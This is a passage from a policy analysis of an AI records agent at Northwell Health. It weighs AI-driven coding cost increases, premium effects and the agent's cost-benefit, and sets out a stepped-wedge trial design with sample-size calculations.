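Insurers' forecasters expect the effect to grow. AJMC's *AI Billing, GLP-1s Among Forces Driving 9% Health Cost Spike* (2026) reports that the consulting firm PwC surveyed actuaries at 27 health plans. Nearly 70% put AI documentation among the three main causes of higher costs in 2027, and about a fifth ranked it first. PwC projects that costs for group plans will rise 9%. The survey shows what insurers believe when they set premiums, and those beliefs can raise premiums even if insurers are wrong about the cause.

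Hospitals reply that their patients are sicker. The American Hospital Association's *Fact Sheet* (2026) cites a 5% rise from 2019 to 2024 in a standard measure of how ill hospital patients are. Hospitals calculate that measure from the same diagnosis codes that insurers distrust, so it can't settle the argument. The association's stronger point is that insurers also gain from coding. The government pays private Medicare Advantage plans more for sicker members, and a federal advisory commission reported in 2025 that coding contributed to $40 billion in overpayments to these plans.

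Some of the increase may come from doctors billing for work they used to leave out of their notes, which raises the bill even when the new codes are accurate. Trilliant Health's *Increased Outpatient Coding Intensity Following Hospital Adoption of AI-Enabled Scribing Warrants Examination* found that at six health systems with AI scribes, the share of new-patient visits billed at the two highest levels rose by about 12 to 20 percentage points from 2018 to 2024. It argues that doctors used to record less work than they did, and that better notes are a likelier explanation than fraud. But it had no comparison group, the billing rules changed in 2021, and AI scribes spread widely only toward the end of the period, so AI can't explain all of the increase.

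Dai, Kvedar and Polsky (2025), in *Policy brief*, expect much of the extra revenue to be temporary. Insurers can audit more claims, pay for a lower level of visit than the doctor billed, or offer lower prices in the next contract. Cigna began automatically reducing many high-level visit claims in October 2025 unless the documentation clearly supported them. Appealing these reductions creates more of the work that Northwell's 400 employees already do. Meanwhile, employers and workers pay higher premiums.

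An agent that can find an old CT scan can also find forgotten diagnoses, although Google has not listed billing codes among its agent's tasks. If the woman with abdominal pain is admitted and her kidneys are still failing, a doctor who reads about last month's test may add acute kidney injury to her chart. The diagnosis would be correct, but it can move her stay into a category that pays the hospital more, which could cost her insurer more than the avoided scan saved.

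### The sums in scale

KFF's *Private Insurance* reports that the average family premium for employer coverage was $28,303 in 2026, up 5%. Workers paid $7,471 of it, up $621, or 9%. They paid about a quarter of the premium but roughly half of that year's increase. An employer that shifts costs to its workers when premiums rise could also keep most of the savings if premiums fell.

If Northwell passed on its entire $10.8 million labor saving through lower prices, its $17.8 billion in patient revenue would fall by 0.06%. A family whose whole premium paid for care at Northwell would save $17 a year, of which the worker would get about $4.50. If Northwell's emergency departments did 100,000 CTs a year, insurers would save $196,000 from avoided scans, which would lower the same premium by about 31 cents. Real families would save less because their premiums also pay for drugs and care at other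 hospitals.

National estimates of waste are far larger. *Eliminating Waste in US Health Care* (Berwick and Hackbarth, 2012) and *Waste in the US Health Care System* (Shrank, Rogstad and Parekh, 2019) both count poor coordination separately from unneeded care. The last column applies the 2019 percentages to 2025 spending of $5.7 trillion, up from $3.8 trillion in 2019.

| Source of waste | Estimate for 2011 | Estimate from 2019 | 2019 estimate at 2025 spending |
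|---|---|---|---|
| Poor coordination | $25–45 billion | $27–78 billion | $41–117 billion |
| Unneeded care | $158–226 billion | $76–101 billion | $114–152 billion |

The update assumes that waste grew as fast as spending, which nobody has checked. The estimates of unneeded care fell by half or more between the two papers, mainly because the researchers counted different things, so neither range is precise.

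Poor coordination, the category closest to D'Angelo's complaint, made up 0.7% to 2.1% of spending in the 2019 estimate. Northwell's proportional share would be roughly $140 million to $410 million a year. But Shrank and colleagues built that estimate from avoidable admissions, complications and readmissions, and did not count repeat scans separately. D'Angelo's broader claim that fragmentation raises costs is therefore more convincing than his CT example. If an outside record shows that the abnormality in a patient's heart tracing is years old and the doctor sends the patient home, Northwell avoids a hospital stay that costs many times as much as a scan. No study of Google's agent has measured whether it prevents such stays.

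### What the agent costs

Google charges per user or by usage, but neither Google nor Northwell has published what Northwell pays. As a rough comparison, *Berta, an Open-Source, Modular AI Scribe for Clinical Documentation* lists prices of $99 to more than $600 per physician per month for AI scribes.

The next table assumes a fee of $300 per user a month and $1 million a year for integration, which includes connectors, security reviews, training and testing. It compares giving the agent to the 280 denial staff who would remain after a 30% cut with giving it to 1,000 emergency doctors. The denial staff spend 5% of their time checking its drafts. The doctors, whose time is valued at $200 an hour, spend one minute on a summary for each of 100,000 patients who might need a CT.

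| Per year | Denial staff | Emergency doctors |
|---|---|---|
| Saving before costs | $10.8 million | $49,000 |
| Fees | −$1.0 million | −$3.6 million |
| Integration | −$1.0 million | −$1.0 million |
| Checking | −$1.3 million | −$0.3 million |
| Net | +$7.5 million | −$4.9 million |

The doctors' column counts what society saves from avoided scans. Under fee-for-service, Northwell's own result would be about $245,000 worse because it would also lose the income from those scans. No reasonable change in the assumptions would make the savings from avoided scans cover the cost of the software, but the labor saved by denial staff could justify it even if that saving were half as large.

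Emergency doctors could still be worth including because of the time they save. At $200 an hour, a $300 monthly fee equals the cost of 90 minutes of a doctor's time. If the agent saved two minutes per patient, after subtracting the time spent checking its output, a doctor would cover the fee with 45 patients a month, or a few shifts' work. This holds only if Northwell turned the saved time into more visits or fewer paid hours.

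Experience with AI scribes suggests that many users won't save that much time. *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026) describes a randomized trial with 238 physicians at UCLA. One scribe reduced the time they spent writing notes by 9.5%, and another had no statistically significant effect. Physicians used the tools in about a third of visits, and roughly 15% never used the one they were given. In a separate comparison of 99 clinicians, a scribe saved about 46 seconds of documentation per patient, but after-hours work in the record increased.

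Northwell should pay by usage until it knows who uses the agent. Under a contract charging $300 per user per month, unused accounts for 15% of 1,000 doctors would cost $540,000 a year.

### How Northwell could measure the effect

Northwell needs to record at least six months of results, and preferably a year, before it introduces the agent, since emergency visits vary with the season. The baseline should include repeat scans, all CTs, missed illnesses, hours spent on appeals and the share of stays that Northwell codes as complex.

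It could then introduce the agent in a few hospitals at a time, in random order, until all of them have it, a design called a stepped-wedge trial. Each hospital provides data from before and after its start date, and hospitals still waiting show what would have happened without the agent. If the order weren't random, the most eager hospitals would go first, the same weakness that affects the San Francisco study. Northwell should also wait until a hospital has used Epic for several months before introducing the agent there, to separate the effects of the two products.

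The number of patients needed depends on how large an effect Northwell wants to detect. Suppose doctors now repeat the CTs of 10% of emergency patients who recently had one elsewhere, and the agent lowers this to 8%. For a trial that randomly assigns individual patients, the standard formula gives the number in each group:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.10 × 0.90 + 0.08 × 0.92] / (0.10 − 0.08)² ≈ 3,200

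The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% chance of a false positive if the agent has no effect, and the 0.84 corresponds to an 80% chance of detecting the fall if it is real. If the agent only matched the 13.6% reduction associated with returning to the same organization, each group would need about 7,200 patients.

Assigning whole hospitals takes more patients than assigning individual patients, because patients at one hospital share the same doctors and habits, so each adds less information. The intracluster correlation measures this similarity. With a correlation of 0.01 and 200 patients per hospital, the trial needs about three times as many patients (1 + 199 × 0.01), or about 9,600 in each group.

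If each hospital contributes 200 patients, a group of 9,600 needs 48 hospitals, and two groups need 96, but Northwell has 28. Recruiting more patients at each hospital would not solve the problem, because with a correlation of 0.01 this kind of trial needs at least 33 hospitals per group however many patients each one contributes. A trial that gave the agent to half of Northwell's hospitals could therefore miss a fall from 10% to 8% even if it ran for years.

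A staggered introduction works better because it compares each hospital with its own past, although a statistician would have to calculate the exact number from Northwell's baseline data. For repeat scans, a simpler method would be to give doctors the summary for a random selection of patients. But doctors who get used to the summaries might start searching for their other patients' outside scans too, which would make the agent look less effective than it is.

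Detecting a change in missed diagnoses requires a larger trial than detecting a change in repeat scans. If 1% of patients normally return within a week with a missed illness, detecting a rise to 1.5% takes about 7,700 patients per group. A trial with 3,200 per group could show that doctors ordered fewer scans but fail to detect a 50% increase in missed illnesses. Northwell should base the trial's size on missed diagnoses.

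Total spending has to be measured from insurers' claims. New York and Connecticut collect claims from many insurers, but employers that pay for their workers' care directly don't have to submit theirs. The 32BJ fund would be a useful partner because it pays for its members' care at every hospital they use. Northwell could start with its own employees' claims, since it presumably pays for their care directly, as most large employers do.

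Spending varies so much between patients that claims data will show only large changes. If the standard deviation over three months is $20,000, a trial would need about 157,000 patients per group to detect an average difference of $200. Avoiding 490 scans per 100,000 patients would save about $2.45 per patient, too little for any realistic trial to detect in total spending. Claims would still be worth collecting because they could show whether higher billing codes had added hundreds of dollars per patient, which a count of canceled scans would miss.
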